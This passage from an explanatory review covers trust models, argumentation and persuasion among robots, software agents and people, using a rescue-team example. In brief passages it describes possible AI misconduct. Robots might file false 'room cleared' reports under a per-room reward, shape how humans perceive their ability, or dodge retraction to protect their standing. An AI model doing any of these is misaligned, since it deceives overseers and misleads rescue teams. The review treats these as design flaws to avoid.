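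1. **Interval.** It puts a 95% interval around the average, −0.10 ± 1.96 × 0.10 / √25, which runs from −0.14 to −0.06.
2. **Labels.** It describes that interval with fuzzy labels, here "bad", "average" and "good". A fuzzy label applies by degrees. If "average" applies fully at a deviation of 0 and fades evenly to nothing at −1 and 1, it applies to degree 0.86 at one end of the interval and 0.94 at the other. CREDIT takes the lower figure, 0.86, as G1's confidence that G2 is average. If "bad" grows evenly from 0 to 1 as the loss grows, the confidence that G2 is bad is 0.06.
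3. **Reputation.** It mixes these figures with the labels that other agents report. The weight on G1's own experience is the number of past dealings divided by a threshold, which Ramchurn set at 50 in the experiments, up to a maximum of 1. After 25 scans, experience and reputation count equally.
4. **Trust.** It finds the deviations that fit all the labels and adds the worst of them to 1, up to a maximum of 1.

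Without reputation, the deviations that fit are again −0.14 to −0.06, and trust is 0.86. If other agents report that G2 is fully average and not at all bad, confidence in "average" and trust both rise to 0.93, so a spotless reputation hides half of the loss that G1 has measured. However, the reports carry the same weight however many there are, and by the fiftieth scan they have no influence.

The labels are meant for communication, although in this example they lead back to the original interval. Agents with different standards can privately decide what counts as late and exchange only the words and the degrees. This works if they agree on how large a loss each word stands for, but Koster doubts that agents can take that kind of common scale for granted.

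A more serious weakness is that the interval gives a range for the average deviation, whereas Ramchurn wants a range that will contain 95% of individual deviations. Because the formula divides by the square root of the number of dealings, the range shrinks as evidence accumulates, even if G2 remains just as erratic. With these figures, a single scan could easily be worth 0.25 less than promised, well outside the "worst" expected loss of 0.14. A trader who makes hundreds of small deals can tolerate such losses, but a rescue team has to worry about a serious failure in any one room.

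CREDIT also accounts for the rules in force. If an institution guarantees part of a contract and compensates any loss, CREDIT removes that part from the record, because good conduct under a guarantee is weak evidence of the partner's trustworthiness. Likewise, if doors stay locked until the commander approves entry, G2's perfect record of waiting for approval is no reason to trust it to wait at an open door.

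### From trust to future agreements

Many models use trust only to choose a partner. CREDIT also uses it to adjust the terms an agent will accept. Suppose G1 needs a scan within 15 minutes, and G2 usually finishes two to four minutes later than it promised. G1 then accepts only promises of 11 minutes or less, so that a scan that is four minutes late still arrives in time. If G2 cannot promise that, they make no agreement. Ramchurn prefers this to excluding bad partners, because a partner that nobody deals with cannot show that it has improved.

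When trust is low, CREDIT also adds terms that would otherwise be left unstated. G1 might normally assume that scanning a lobby includes the space behind the reception desk, but it would say so to a robot it distrusts. In Ramchurn's simulations, agents that trusted each other enough to skip two such terms reached a deal in an average of 3.08 offers instead of 3.47, with almost no loss in the deal's value.

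Ramchurn tested whether the narrower limits protect an agent by simulating a market in which providers sold internet bandwidth to users. Either side could cheat after signing. For example, providers could overcharge and users could pay late. In the main test, an agent that always kept its word began with full trust in a partner that always cheated as much as it could. The honest agent signed 39 contracts, on steadily tougher terms, before its limits left no room for a deal. It signed 32 when its starting trust was about 0.96, and 11 when it was 0.91. Pairs of honest agents kept trading indefinitely.

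These figures assume that half of the combined bargaining range was acceptable to both sides. The cheat got 8 contracts when that share was a tenth and 494 when it was nine tenths. CREDIT protects an agent by narrowing the range that both sides accept, so protection takes longer when that range starts out wide.

Other partners cheated only by degrees. Ramchurn compared CREDIT with models by Witkowski and colleagues and by Marsh, and counted the contracts that an honest agent signed before it stopped:

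| Maximum cheating, as a share of the possible range | Witkowski's model | CREDIT | Marsh's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13 | No limit | No limit |
| 0.4 | 13 | No limit | No limit |
| 0.6 | 13 | 42 | No limit |
| 0.8 | 13 | 39 | No limit |
| 0.9 | 13 | 39 | No limit |

Witkowski's model cuts trust by a fixed fraction after any breach, so an agent using it stopped dealing with a slightly unreliable partner as quickly as with a very unreliable one. Marsh's model multiplies trust by the value of the issue, which reduced the effect of breaches so much that the agent never stopped dealing with unreliable partners. Only the agent using CREDIT distinguished between the partners. It also did well with a partner that cheated every other time, because its tougher terms made each contract the partner kept worth 0.58 instead of 0.45. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other two models, since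 Ramchurn had to adapt them to adjust bargaining limits, which neither was designed to do.

Ramchurn set the reputations by hand before each run. The 39-contract delay therefore shows how much harm one false reputation can do, but no witness lied during the simulations, and the agents could not find out which witnesses to believe. A rescue team also cannot wait for 39 bad scans, and it cannot always refuse to deal with a partner, as a trader can. If G2 is the only robot that fits through a gap, nobody can search the room beyond it unless the team relies on G2.

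### Ability, willingness and dependence

The psychologists Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone include that kind of need in their account of trust. They argued in 2000 that trust is "much more than subjective probability", and their account derives it from several beliefs about the trustee, which Centeio Jorge and colleagues summarize as competence (ability), willingness and dependence. G1 trusts G2 with a room if it believes that G2 can scan it, that G2 will do so, and that G1 needs G2 for the job or is better off leaving it to G2. For a machine, willingness can mean that its planner will put this task ahead of its other tasks, without anything like a human intention.

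A success rate can hide these differences. Suppose G2 and a borrowed robot, H, have each made 15 good scans out of 20, so both score 16/22, or 0.73. G2 failed only in dusty rooms, where its scanner doesn't work, while H failed only when the agency that owns it sent a more urgent request and it broke off its scan. G2 is the better choice for a clean room when H's agency is busy with another emergency, but H is the better choice for a dusty room when the agency is unlikely to need it.

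The remedies differ too. Someone can clean or replace G2's scanner, but H needs an agreement with its owner, because neither a new lens nor a promise to try harder would help.

Counting can largely handle this difference if G1 keeps separate tallies for clean and dusty rooms. In clean rooms G2 has 15 successes and no failures, a score of 16/17 or 0.94, and in dusty rooms it has five failures and no successes, a score of 1/7 or 0.14. This makes counting and reasoning about causes look less opposed. But G1 has to know which conditions to separate. Splitting twenty scans by dust, light, battery level, floor and time of day would leave groups too small to learn from. With a belief about why G2 fails, G1 can separate only the condition that matters and also judge G2 in conditions with no record, such as a room full of smoke. If the belief is wrong, it will mislead G1 in those cases, and twenty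 scans are not much to test it with.

### The objection that robots do not lie

One could argue that a team of robots doesn't need trust models designed to deal with cheating traders, because a robot gains nothing by lying and its teammates could just believe its reports.

The objection is mistaken because an honest report can still be wrong. If G2's cracked scanner misses someone, G2 will honestly report the room clear, and that person may die. Several studies reviewed by Vinanzi and colleagues deal with this problem. In two by Rishwaraj and colleagues, a swarm of robots searches for targets and shares its findings, but some of the robots have malfunctioning sensors. Ramchurn's partial cheats don't need a bad motive either. One example is a customer whose payments always take two extra days because they are cheques sent by post.

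Trust models are for faults that self-tests miss, such as the crack in G2's scanner, which neither G2's own software nor anyone else detected. This answers the stronger objection, that robots could diagnose themselves and report their own faults. Where they can, a fault message is better than any amount of inference from past scans. Trust models also need verifiers to establish which scans were good.

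The objection has some force against the willingness part of these models. If one organisation owns every robot and gives them all the same goal, they may only need a record of how well each teammate does each task under given conditions. That record is not enough once H joins the team with another owner's priorities, or if a designer rewards robots for each room they report cleared, since a false report then earns the same reward as a true one.

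### Mutual trust between a robot and a person

When a person joins the pair, each side's trust can affect the other's conduct. The formalisation by Centeio Jorge and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, sets out what would have to hold for trust to be appropriate in both directions. In their belief notation, with r for the robot and c for the commander, there are three conditions:

- B_r(TW_c(r)) = TW_c(r). The robot's trust in the commander matches how trustworthy the commander is towards the robot.
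- B_r(B_c(TW_r(c))) = B_c(TW_r(c)) = TW_r(c). The robot correctly estimates the commander's trust in it, and that trust matches the robot's trustworthiness.
- B_r(TW_r(c)) = TW_r(c). The robot is right about its own trustworthiness.

The last condition is easy to overlook. Suppose G1 has an undetected fault and succeeds only half the time, but it rates itself at 0.9, the commander trusts it at 0.9, and G1 correctly estimates the commander's trust. Because these values match, G1 has no reason to warn the commander, even though the commander badly overtrusts it.

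Their running example is a car that a person drives by following the software's instructions, with the software taking over in dangerous situations. To decide when to take over, the software must predict whether the driver will follow an instruction, so it needs to estimate how far it can trust the driver. In the seven papers on autonomous vehicles that Vinanzi and colleagues reviewed, the vehicle was always the one being trusted, so models of this kind remain to be built and tested.

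Centeio Jorge and colleagues propose that a robot estimate a person's trustworthiness as a weighted sum of its beliefs about the person's ability, benevolence and integrity, three qualities from the 1995 model by Mayer and colleagues. All three depend on the task and the surroundings, and benevolence and integrity also depend on the robot. For example, if the commander offers to steer G1 down a narrow corridor by hand, G1 might rate the commander's ability at 0.9, benevolence at 0.6 and integrity at 0.8. With weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the sum is 0.81.

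If smoke then blocks the camera completely, ability falls to 0 but the sum falls only to 0.36. Yet G1 cannot get down a corridor that the commander cannot see, regardless of the commander's goodwill. Multiplying the qualities or taking the lowest would give 0 instead.

The proposal's measures of benevolence and integrity are also open to doubt. It treats a person's trust in the robot as a sign of benevolence, but a commander can trust G1 completely and still sacrifice it without a thought. If each side's trust also raises the other's, both could rise without anyone's performance changing. Integrity is defined as the similarity between the person's ranking of values and the robot's. When the robot does not know the person's values, it averages what other agents believe about the person's integrity, which has all the problems of relying on witnesses.

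Centeio Jorge and colleagues did not test the formalisation, and they do not specify how a robot would form these beliefs. They suggest that a robot could adjust a person's trust by changing its own trustworthiness "or simply how it lets the human perceive it". Changing the person's perception would serve their aim only if the robot did so honestly, because a robot that looked more capable than it is would break the second condition.

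### Robots that judge people

A robot cannot see a person's ability or intentions directly, so it must rely on outward signs. *Artificial Trust as a Tool in Human-AI Teams* (Centeio Jorge, Tielman and Jonker, 2022) uses a distinction by Falcone and others between *krypta*, the inner qualities that make someone trustworthy, and *manifesta*, the signs others can observe.

The studies in the review by Vinanzi and colleagues use very different signs of trustworthiness. Some robots track how well a person does the task or how long the person takes to respond. In a 2019 study by Vinanzi and others, a humanoid robot looked for markers with a person's help and had to recognise when the helper was tricking it. Another model estimates trustworthiness from the sound and wording of a conversation about running a space station. In a simulation by Tjøstheim and colleagues, trust depends on familiar facial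 features and gentle touch.

It is much less clear how well such signs predict what a teammate will do. For their 2022 paper, Centeio Jorge, Tielman and Jonker had 54 people work with software agents to collect products in a simulated supermarket. They conclude that an agent can form trust from behaviour that reveals ability, benevolence and integrity, but give no figure for how often its predictions would be right. They also found that people's strategies varied with effort and reward. If someone leaves a distant item on the shelf, a robot cannot tell from this alone whether the person is unhelpful or decided that the item was not worth the walk.

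Robots' uses for trust judgments vary as much as the signs they rely on. In one example in the review, a robot helping someone lay a table learns that the person often drops dishes, so it offers to carry the plates and suggests that the person bring the cutlery. It is judging one skill from direct evidence, and a mistake would do little harm. In another example, a robot watches a shop for suspicious behaviour. This robot is judging character, and its mistakes mostly affect innocent people. If 5 customers in 1,000 steal, and the robot flags 80% of thieves and 5% of everyone else, it will flag 4 thieves and about 50 honest customers.

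Fairness is a particular concern when the signs have nothing to do with the task. A slow answer may come from a stammer or from speaking a second language, and people can do little about how their faces look. A model trained on past ratings of who seems trustworthy will also learn the raters' prejudices. Even a fair record of performance can lead to unfair treatment if the robot acts on it too firmly. If the robot takes over the plates permanently, the person cannot show that a bad wrist caused the trouble and has since healed. Ramchurn's reason for continuing to negotiate with bad partners applies more strongly here, and it favours small, occasional trials over permanent exclusion.

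The privacy objection applies even to accurate judgements. To trust a firefighter appropriately, G1 would log hesitations, errors and perhaps signs of stress, and an employer could later use that log to decide on a promotion. Forgetting keeps the trust estimate current, and it also limits this risk if G1 deletes the old records rather than just giving them less weight.

A robot should still treat some teammates as more reliable than others. If a commander has been awake for thirty hours and has twice steered G1 into the same wall, G1 should allow for a third collision. The first two are enough evidence for this, so G1 does not need to analyse the commander's face, and it can say openly why it proposes to take over the steering.

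## How software agents persuade one another

G1 reports room 12 clear, but D, flying past the window, has filmed G1 leaving with half the floor unscanned. D can lower its own trust in G1, but that won't help a survivor in the room unless D also persuades G1 to withdraw the report or the commander's tablet to disregard it. The two main ways software agents can do this are to give reasons that bear on the claim or to offer something in exchange for a change of plan.

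### Persuasion as a dialogue game

In 1995, the philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe classified dialogues by what the participants know and what they want. In a persuasion dialogue, one participant tries to change what another believes. In an inquiry, nobody knows the answer yet. In a negotiation, the participants bargain over something scarce.

In *A study measuring the impact of shared decision making in a human-robot team*, Azhar and Sklar (2016) built this classification into a robot. The robot stores its own beliefs separately from its beliefs about what its partner believes, and compares the two to decide which dialogue to start. If it believes a room is clear and thinks its partner believes the opposite, it can start a persuasion dialogue. If it thinks they agree, it has no reason to start one. This means the robot can miss a disagreement. For example, if D wrongly assumes that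 G1 already knows its scan was incomplete, D will not bring it up.

Formal persuasion dialogues are games with rules for how they begin, what each player may say and how they end. Each player has a commitment store, a public list of the claims it has made and not withdrawn. These claims may differ from the player's private beliefs, but the other players can check them for contradictions.

In Ogunniye, Toniolo and Oren's *A Dynamic Model of Trust in Dialogues*, a player's only moves are to assert a claim, contradict another player's argument, retract an argument of its own, or leave the exchange. In the dispute about room 12, G1 asserts that the room is clear, and D contradicts this with an argument that the scan was incomplete. G1 can then contradict D's argument or retract its own. It can't repeat itself, because a player may not reuse an argument, and each new argument has to attack an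 earlier one.

In the usual formal treatment, which owes much to the logician Henry Prakken, the player who makes the claim wins if the other concedes it and loses by retracting it. D wins if G1 retracts its report. If both players run out of moves without a concession or retraction, the dialogue ends in stalemate. Winning changes what the players have publicly committed to, but the winner may still be wrong. G1, for example, might have to retract a true report because it can't prove it.

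### Working out which arguments survive

After an exchange of arguments, the software on a commander's tablet still has to determine which ones to accept. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a method that needs only a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. A group of arguments defends an argument if the group contains a counterattack against each of that argument's attackers. To find the acceptable arguments, the method starts with an empty group, adds every argument that the group defends, and repeats this step until nothing changes.

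G1's argument, A, is that it scanned room 12, so the room is clear. D's argument, B, is that G1 left half the floor unscanned, so the scan was incomplete. B attacks A. Nothing attacks B, so it needs no defence and joins the group at once. A cannot join because nothing in the group attacks B, so the tablet rejects G1's claim.

Suppose G1 adds argument C, that it scanned the other half of the floor through a connecting door that D couldn't see. C attacks B. The tablet accepts C first, and C then defends A, so A is acceptable again and B is not. Another argument could reverse the conclusion again. The team will move on if it stops listening after C, though it would have searched the room again if it had stopped after B.

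Some disputes have no clear result. If D's thermal camera picks up a heat source the size of a person, D can argue that somebody is in the room. This argument and G1's contradict each other, so each attacks the other, and the procedure accepts neither. Ogunniye and colleagues use a more permissive version of the theory, which allows several acceptable groups of arguments. Here one group contains G1's argument and the other contains D's. An argument is sceptically justified if it belongs to every such group and credulously justified if it belongs to at least one. It makes sense for a rescue team to require sceptical justification before calling a room clear, but only credulous justification before treating it as possibly occupied.

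D's two arguments also establish different things. If D shows that somebody is in the room, the team knows where to send help. If D shows only that the scan was incomplete, the team no longer has a reason to think the room is clear, but it has no new evidence that anyone is inside, so the room goes back on the list of rooms to search.

### Arguments that carry their source's trust

In Dung's basic framework, every attack succeeds, no matter which agent makes it. This suits a team poorly if one robot has a cracked scanner. *Using argumentation to reason about trust and belief* (Tang, Cai and colleagues, 2011) therefore connects each part of an argument to the agent that supplied it. An agent believes a piece of information only as far as it trusts the source. In the version the paper covers in most detail, an argument is as strong as its weakest part.

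In their example, John is deciding whether to see Pedro Almodóvar's *Talk to Her*. Dave tells him that independent films by Almodóvar are worth watching, and Jane tells him that Spanish independent films are not. John is certain of the facts about the film, so the strength of each argument depends only on how much he trusts the adviser. He trusts Dave at 0.8 and Jane at 0.7, so he goes to see the film.

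The same rule can go badly wrong in room 12. In the film example, an argument defeats one it attacks only if its own conclusion is more strongly believed. Suppose the tablet trusts G1 at 0.9 and D at 0.7. D's objection then has a strength of 0.7 against 0.9 for G1's claim, so the objection fails and the false claim stands.

Ogunniye and colleagues go further and reverse such an attack, so that G1's claim defeats D's objection. If the tablet merely ignored the attack, it would accept both that G1's scan had cleared the room and that the scan was incomplete. Reversing the attack keeps the accepted arguments consistent, but in this case it makes the tablet reject D's objection, which is correct.

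The two methods also treat ties differently. If the tablet trusts G1 and D equally, D's objection fails under the rule in the film example because it isn't stronger than its target. It succeeds under the rule of Ogunniye and colleagues, where an attack fails only when the target's source has more trust than the attacker's. Their rule is safer for a search team, since a needless second scan takes only a few minutes and a missed survivor may die.

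The underlying mistake is to use one trust value for everything an agent says. Trust can help settle an argument only if it concerns the point in dispute. G1 may deserve 0.9 for recognising people in the areas it scans, but much less for judging whether it has covered the whole floor. D may be unreliable at spotting people through smoke but very good at filming where a wheeled robot has been. If the tablet assigned G1 a trust value of 0.6 on coverage and D a value of 0.95, D's objection would succeed.

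Second-hand trust raises another problem, because the way an agent calculates it can decide a dispute. Tang and colleagues let an agent trust someone it has never met if another agent it trusts does, and they discuss several ways to calculate how much. Suppose the tablet trusts G1 at 0.75 from direct experience. It knows D only through the fire service's control room, which it trusts at 0.9 and which trusts D at 0.8. If the tablet takes the lowest value along the chain, it trusts D at 0.8 and D wins the dispute. If it multiplies the values, it trusts D at 0.72 and G1 wins, although the room, the robots and the evidence are the same. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that trust passes along a chain only under certain conditions, and a designer who applies their method has to decide whether those conditions hold.

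The record of sources is probably the most useful part of the system for a rescue team. If someone discovers at noon that plaster cracked G2's scanner at ten, the tablet can find every conclusion that depended on reports G2 made after ten. If the tablet stored only the conclusions, the team would have to doubt either all of them or none of them.

### Trust that changes during the argument

In the system of Tang and colleagues, trust is an input and the argument doesn't change it. Ogunniye and colleagues designed theirs for disputes in which what the participants say affects how far others believe them afterwards, as happens to a witness caught lying in court. Each participant ranks the others by trust and revises the ranking at the end of each round. Three things lower a participant's position:

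- It has made arguments that contradict each other.
- It has made an argument that another participant's argument defeats.
- It has retracted an argument under attack.

Participants can disagree about which of these faults is worst. In the worked example, three agents debate the death penalty over two rounds. The first agent contradicts itself, and the second makes an argument that it can't defend. The third agent considers the indefensible argument worse than the contradiction, so after the first round it ranks the first agent above the second. In the second round each of them makes an argument that fails, but the second agent also makes one that nobody defeats, and the third agent reverses the order of the other two. It ranks itself first both times. A participant that also judges will tend to favor itself in this way, so a team would do better to leave the verdict to an agent outside the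 dispute.

Applied to room 12, the rules can make matters worse before they make them better. The tablet starts out trusting G1 more than D, so it reverses D's attack, and G1's false claim defeats D's true objection. Having an argument defeated by another agent's is one of the faults that lower trust, so the tablet trusts D even less in the next round, and D's next objection is even more likely to fail. Ogunniye and colleagues recognise this feedback in human disputes and want their model to reproduce it. That may suit a model of how people argue, but it is a defect in a robot that has to find out whether a room is clear, because D loses trust merely for having had little to begin with.

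The retraction rule can also penalise a robot for correcting a mistake. If G1 checks its log, finds that D is right and withdraws its report, trust in G1 falls, even though persuasion dialogues are meant to bring about such corrections. A robot designed to protect its standing would learn to leave the exchange instead. Ogunniye and colleagues partly allow for this, since a participant may treat a retraction as a minor fault when the retracting agent has learned something and as a serious one when it has run out of replies, but the two cases can look the same to other agents.

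The rules work better when the unreliable agent contradicts itself. Suppose G1 also reports that it entered room 12 at 10:01 and left at 10:03, having earlier told the team that a full scan takes six minutes. These statements conflict with its claim to have finished, so the tablet reduces trust in G1, and D's objections start to succeed. But by then the discussion may have moved on to room 13. In the worked example, each round has its own topic and arguments, so a rescue team would also need a rule for reopening old conclusions. The source records of Tang and colleagues could provide one.

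Agents can also argue about trust. In *Meta-Argumentation Frameworks for Multi-party Dialogues*, Ogunniye, Toniolo and Oren arrange arguments on three levels. The lowest level contains arguments about the topic, such as whether room 12 is clear. The middle level concerns whether to trust those arguments and the attacks between them, and the top level concerns whether to trust the agents that made them. The software settles the top level first and works down, keeping only the arguments that still have support from the levels above.

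This lets D make a better case by arguing that nobody should rely on G1's account of its own scans, and citing the two-minute visit as evidence. The tablet weighs that argument on its merits and can revise its conclusion before the round ends. But an argument at the top level affects everything below it. In another version of the death penalty debate, one agent contradicts itself, and this counts against every argument it has made, including one that no other argument had defeated. If the tablet treated G1 this way, it would reopen every room G1 had searched that morning. That would be right if G1 always skips half the floor, but very wasteful if it did so only once because debris blocked its way. A narrower argument, that G1's reports are unreliable for rooms with blocked floors, would reopen fewer rooms.

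The two papers by Ogunniye and colleagues and the one by Tang and colleagues illustrate their systems with examples but don't test them on people or robots. The papers show what follows from the systems' rules, but not whether a team using the systems would find more survivors.

### Persuasion by promises

D can sometimes persuade another agent to act without changing its beliefs about the facts. For example, D could ask G1 to scan room 12 again and promise to scout the next corridor for G1 in return. G1 then changes its plans, though it may still believe that its first scan was complete.

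Ramchurn's persuasive negotiation relies on promises of this kind. Two agents negotiate twice, but the second time only if the first negotiation succeeds. During the first, an agent can attach a reward to its offer or ask for one. The reward limits what the agents may agree to the second time. For example, if two robots share a charging dock, one can offer the other at least 30 minutes of the next hour in exchange for using the dock now. They still have to negotiate the exact time, but within a narrower range.

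Ramchurn also considered threats but decided against them. An agent that doesn't know its partner's preferences can hardly make a credible threat, and carrying one out may hurt the agent too. Threats also come close to coercion and tend to end working relationships.

An agent uses the method as follows.

1. It works out an offer for the current negotiation and calculates how much more it would need from the next one to reach its overall target.
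2. If the offer gives away more than it takes, the agent asks for a reward. If it takes more than it gives, the agent promises one. If the two balance, it makes the offer without a reward.
3. It sets the size of the reward so that it can still reach its target.
4. The other agent adds the value of the offer to the value it expects from the next negotiation under the promised limits, with a deduction for the delay. It accepts if the total is at least as good as what it would get from its own next proposal.

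Both sides can gain because they differ in how much they value having something now rather than later. A robot with an almost empty battery needs the dock at once, while one with half its charge left can wait in exchange for a longer turn.

Ramchurn simulated pairs of agents that bargained over four issues. Some used standard tactics, such as copying the partner's concessions or holding out until the deadline. Others used the same tactics with rewards added, and a third group used a tactic that Ramchurn designed around rewards. The values in the table combine both agents' results, and each agent could get at most 1 from each negotiation.

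| Tactics | Offers per encounter | Encounters ending in agreement | Value per agreement | Value per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no rewards | 547.5 | 87% | 1.84 | 1.60 |
| Standard, with rewards | 58 | 99% | 1.90 | 1.88 |
| Designed around rewards | 26.3 | 100% | 2.03 | 2.03 |

Rewards cut the number of offers by about 90%. When Ramchurn added them to the standard tactics, the value per encounter rose by 17%, mainly because fewer encounters failed, while the agreements themselves were only about 3% better. Ramchurn's specially designed tactic also improved the agreements. Agents using the standard tactics open with greedy offers, so they promise rewards first and ask for them only late in the negotiation. An agent using Ramchurn's tactic can do either from the start, and it looks for the combination its partner will like best among those equally good for itself.

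An agent can also gain by being demanding. Ramchurn kept one agent's target at 0.5 and raised the other's. When the raised target passed 0.75, the demanding agent got more and its partner got less, but the number of offers rose sharply and the total value fell. The partner still agreed almost every time because its own target was low. A team with a shared goal would lose value this way and gain nothing in return.

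### Why a promise needs trust

In these simulations the agents always kept their promises, because the rules bound them to. Real robots may not. Suppose H, the borrowed robot, asks G1 to give up battery time that is worth 4 to G1, and promises to help G1 clear rubble later, which is worth 6. G1 loses the 4 for certain and gains the 6 only if H keeps its word. If t is the probability that it will, G1 should agree only if

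6t > 4, or t > 2/3.

At a trust of 0.8, the promise is worth 4.8 and G1 gains by accepting. At 0.6, it is worth 3.6 and G1 should refuse, although both robots would be better off if G1 could rely on H. If there is also a 10% chance that the mission will end before the help is due, the promise is worth 5.4t, and the trust G1 needs to accept rises to 0.74.

H's overall score of 0.73 is above two thirds, but H failed only when its owner called it away. So G1 should base t on how busy the owner is likely to be when the help is due.

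G1 can also limit the risk by splitting the deal. It could give up half the battery time, worth 2, for half the help, worth 3, and offer the rest only after H has delivered. The threshold for the first exchange is still two thirds, but G1 can lose only 2, and it learns something about H's reliability before risking more. For promises that nobody can enforce, Ramchurn suggests letting CREDIT record any breach and toughen the terms of later agreements.

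### Arguments from what one agent owes another

An agent that already has an obligation may need only a reminder rather than a new promise. Karunatillake, Jennings and colleagues (2009), in *Dialogue games that agents play within a society*, studied agents that persuade one another by pointing to the duties that come with their roles. In their model, a relationship between two roles contains commitments that the agent in one role owes to the agent in the other. The first agent is obliged to act, and the second has the right to demand the action, ask why it hasn't happened and sometimes claim compensation.

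Their example is a student who owes a supervisor a thesis, while the supervisor owes the student comments on it. The obligations belong to the roles, so the student has to write the thesis even if the department has not yet appointed a supervisor. Each obligation has a strength between 0 and 1, because agents often owe incompatible things to different people. A student who also works on a project may have to choose between the thesis and the project manager's deadline.

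Each step also gives the other agent something to dispute. If D demands a second scan from G1 because G1 is the searcher for the ground floor, G1 can answer that the commander gave that role to G2 ten minutes ago. G1 can also agree that it has the role but deny that the role includes second scans, or cite a stronger obligation elsewhere. If G1 is right about its role, D learns not to repeat the mistake.

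Karunatillake and colleagues tested the effect of arguing in simulations of 30 agents, each with 20 to 30 tasks that required help from others. The agents had incomplete knowledge of who held which roles and what those roles involved. An agent whose request failed could claim compensation in both conditions, but could argue about how much the other agent owed in only one. When agents started with 40% of this knowledge about roles missing, those that argued knew about 90% of it by the end, and those that didn't stayed at 60%. When half was missing, arguing reduced the number of negotiation messages by about 12%, from 335,424 to 294,322, and added very few messages of its own. The agents that argued also earned more in total.

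Arguing made no difference when agents had complete knowledge, because they had nothing to argue about, or when they knew nothing about their obligations, because they never noticed when someone broke one. The advantage of arguing shrank as the number of roles grew from 3 to 20, because an agent that had forgotten one obligation could usually appeal to another. With 20 roles, the advantage was significant only when agents lacked 80 to 90% of the knowledge.

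These results are encouraging, but arguing was easier in the simulation than it would be in a damaged building. The agents never lied, and when two of them disagreed about a role, the simulation had a procedure for determining who was right. Karunatillake and colleagues made this procedure fail to give an answer in a fixed share of cases, and arguing still helped even when failures were frequent. But leaving a dispute unresolved does much less harm than resolving it wrongly. In room 12, there is no procedure for determining who is right unless another robot goes to look.

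### A robot that had to reach agreement

The experiment by Azhar and Sklar replaced simulated partners with people. Sixty participants, nearly all undergraduates, each played a treasure hunt with two robots. One robot, Mary, followed the participant's instructions. The other, Fiona, had to reach agreement with the participant before acting. Twenty-seven participants worked with physical robots in an arena they could not see during the game, and 33 worked with simulated ones. Half the participants started with Mary and half with Fiona.

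The robot lost energy whenever it moved, used its sensors or sent a picture, so it couldn't search everywhere. The team had to decide which rooms to visit, in what order, and whether the pictures showed treasure. With Mary, the participant made all these decisions. With Fiona, the participant and the robot each planned a route, and then they compared the two. If they disagreed, each could give reasons, with the participant choosing replies from a restricted menu. The robot's reasoning used a partial implementation of the system by Tang and colleagues.

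Teams took longer to plan with Fiona but then finished faster, travelled less and scored higher. All four differences were statistically significant. Participants also trusted Fiona more, found it easier to collaborate with and felt they understood the task better. They did not report significantly more mental effort, although Azhar and Sklar had expected arguing with a robot to be tiring. Most participants preferred Fiona for both simple and complex tasks.

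Fiona's shorter routes and faster runs could come from its route planning rather than from arguing with participants. Fiona used an algorithm to propose an order for the rooms, while participants who worked with Mary had to judge the order by eye from a map without distances or coordinates. Mary used the same algorithm, but only to get from one room to the next. A third robot that displayed its proposed route and then obeyed the participant's decision would have separated the two explanations. If teams did as well with that robot as with Fiona, the benefit would come from the information and not from the need to agree.

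The trust ratings have a similar problem, since people may trust a robot more because it has given them a good route. Fiona also could not act until the participant agreed, which added planning time. This delay was harmless in a treasure hunt but could endanger people in a rescue. The robot also assumed that its partner always told the truth, which Azhar and Sklar acknowledge would limit the system outside the laboratory.

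### Agents that argue in ordinary language

All these systems need designers to define the permitted moves and specify which statements contradict which. Agents built on large language models need much less of this specified in advance, because they can exchange ordinary text. One of them could read that G1 spent two minutes in room 12 and that a full scan takes six, and object without any rule that connects the two statements. Dung's method can only calculate what follows from such an objection after somebody has made it.

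Ordinary text also removes some of the protections. A formal player can't use the same argument twice, but a language model can word one claim in five different ways, and the software has to recognise the repetition. A formal system also keeps its trust in a source separate from the content of the message. A language model takes in a teammate's claim, tone and name together, and may not keep any explicit record of how much each counted. If G1 states confidently and at length that room 12 is clear, and D objects in one short line, the model could side with G1 because of the wording. Two such agents could then settle on the wrong answer without either breaking a rule.

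Agreement between G1 and the tablet would also be weaker evidence than it looks. If both run on the same language model, they may misread a report in the same way, so the tablet's agreement would add little to G1's claim. The same problem arose with the forwarded reports, when the tablet repeated D's twenty scans and G1 counted them as new.

Some remedies follow from the older models. The software around a language model can keep a commitment store, so that G1's statement about six-minute scans is still on record when G1 claims to have finished in two minutes. It can label each claim with the agent that first made it, as Tang and colleagues do, and count a repeated claim only once. It can also require an agent that changes its answer to name the argument that changed it. If the tablet drops D's objection and can cite only G1's insistence, the commander has a good reason to send someone back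 to room 12.

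## When robots persuade people

G1 may also have to persuade people outside the team. Suppose it finds an office worker heading for the lobby, where the ceiling is close to collapse, and needs to send her to the rear exit instead. She has never seen G1 before, and they have no time to discuss it. In the best-known experiments on situations like this, most people followed the robot, even when it had just made mistakes.

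### A robot in a smoke-filled hallway

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, staged a fire for volunteers who did not know what the study was about. A robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey and read an article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, and for some volunteers it went into the wrong room first and circled twice. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit with red LEDs, pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The marked doorway they had entered through was in another direction.

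Of the 42 volunteers in Georgia Tech's emergency evacuation study, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit, Robinette told R&D World. The Georgia Tech Research Institute's announcement, *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), quotes Robinette as saying that all of them followed it, but that is true only of the main comparison. Wagner's *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* lists 13 people in that comparison whose robot had guided them efficiently and 13 whose robot had taken a roundabout route, and all 26 followed it. The other 16 volunteers took part in small extra trials with a robot that had broken down, was immobilized or gave incorrect guidance during the emergency. So 11 of these 16 followed the robot, some even when it directed them towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

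Following the robot in the main trials wasn't clearly a mistake. There was smoke in the hallway people had entered by, and office buildings usually have a back exit. A robot that gets lost on the way to a conference room may still know where the exits are. According to Wagner's slides, few participants noticed the exit sign, and participants gave the emergency low scores for realism. Some may have followed because they saw no alternative or thought the alarm was part of the study. The dark room is better evidence of overtrust, but only six people received incorrect guidance.

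A larger study also found a high rate of following. In *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning the 112 participants, who were alone or in groups. A robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit, and about 95% followed it.

### Mistakes and crowds

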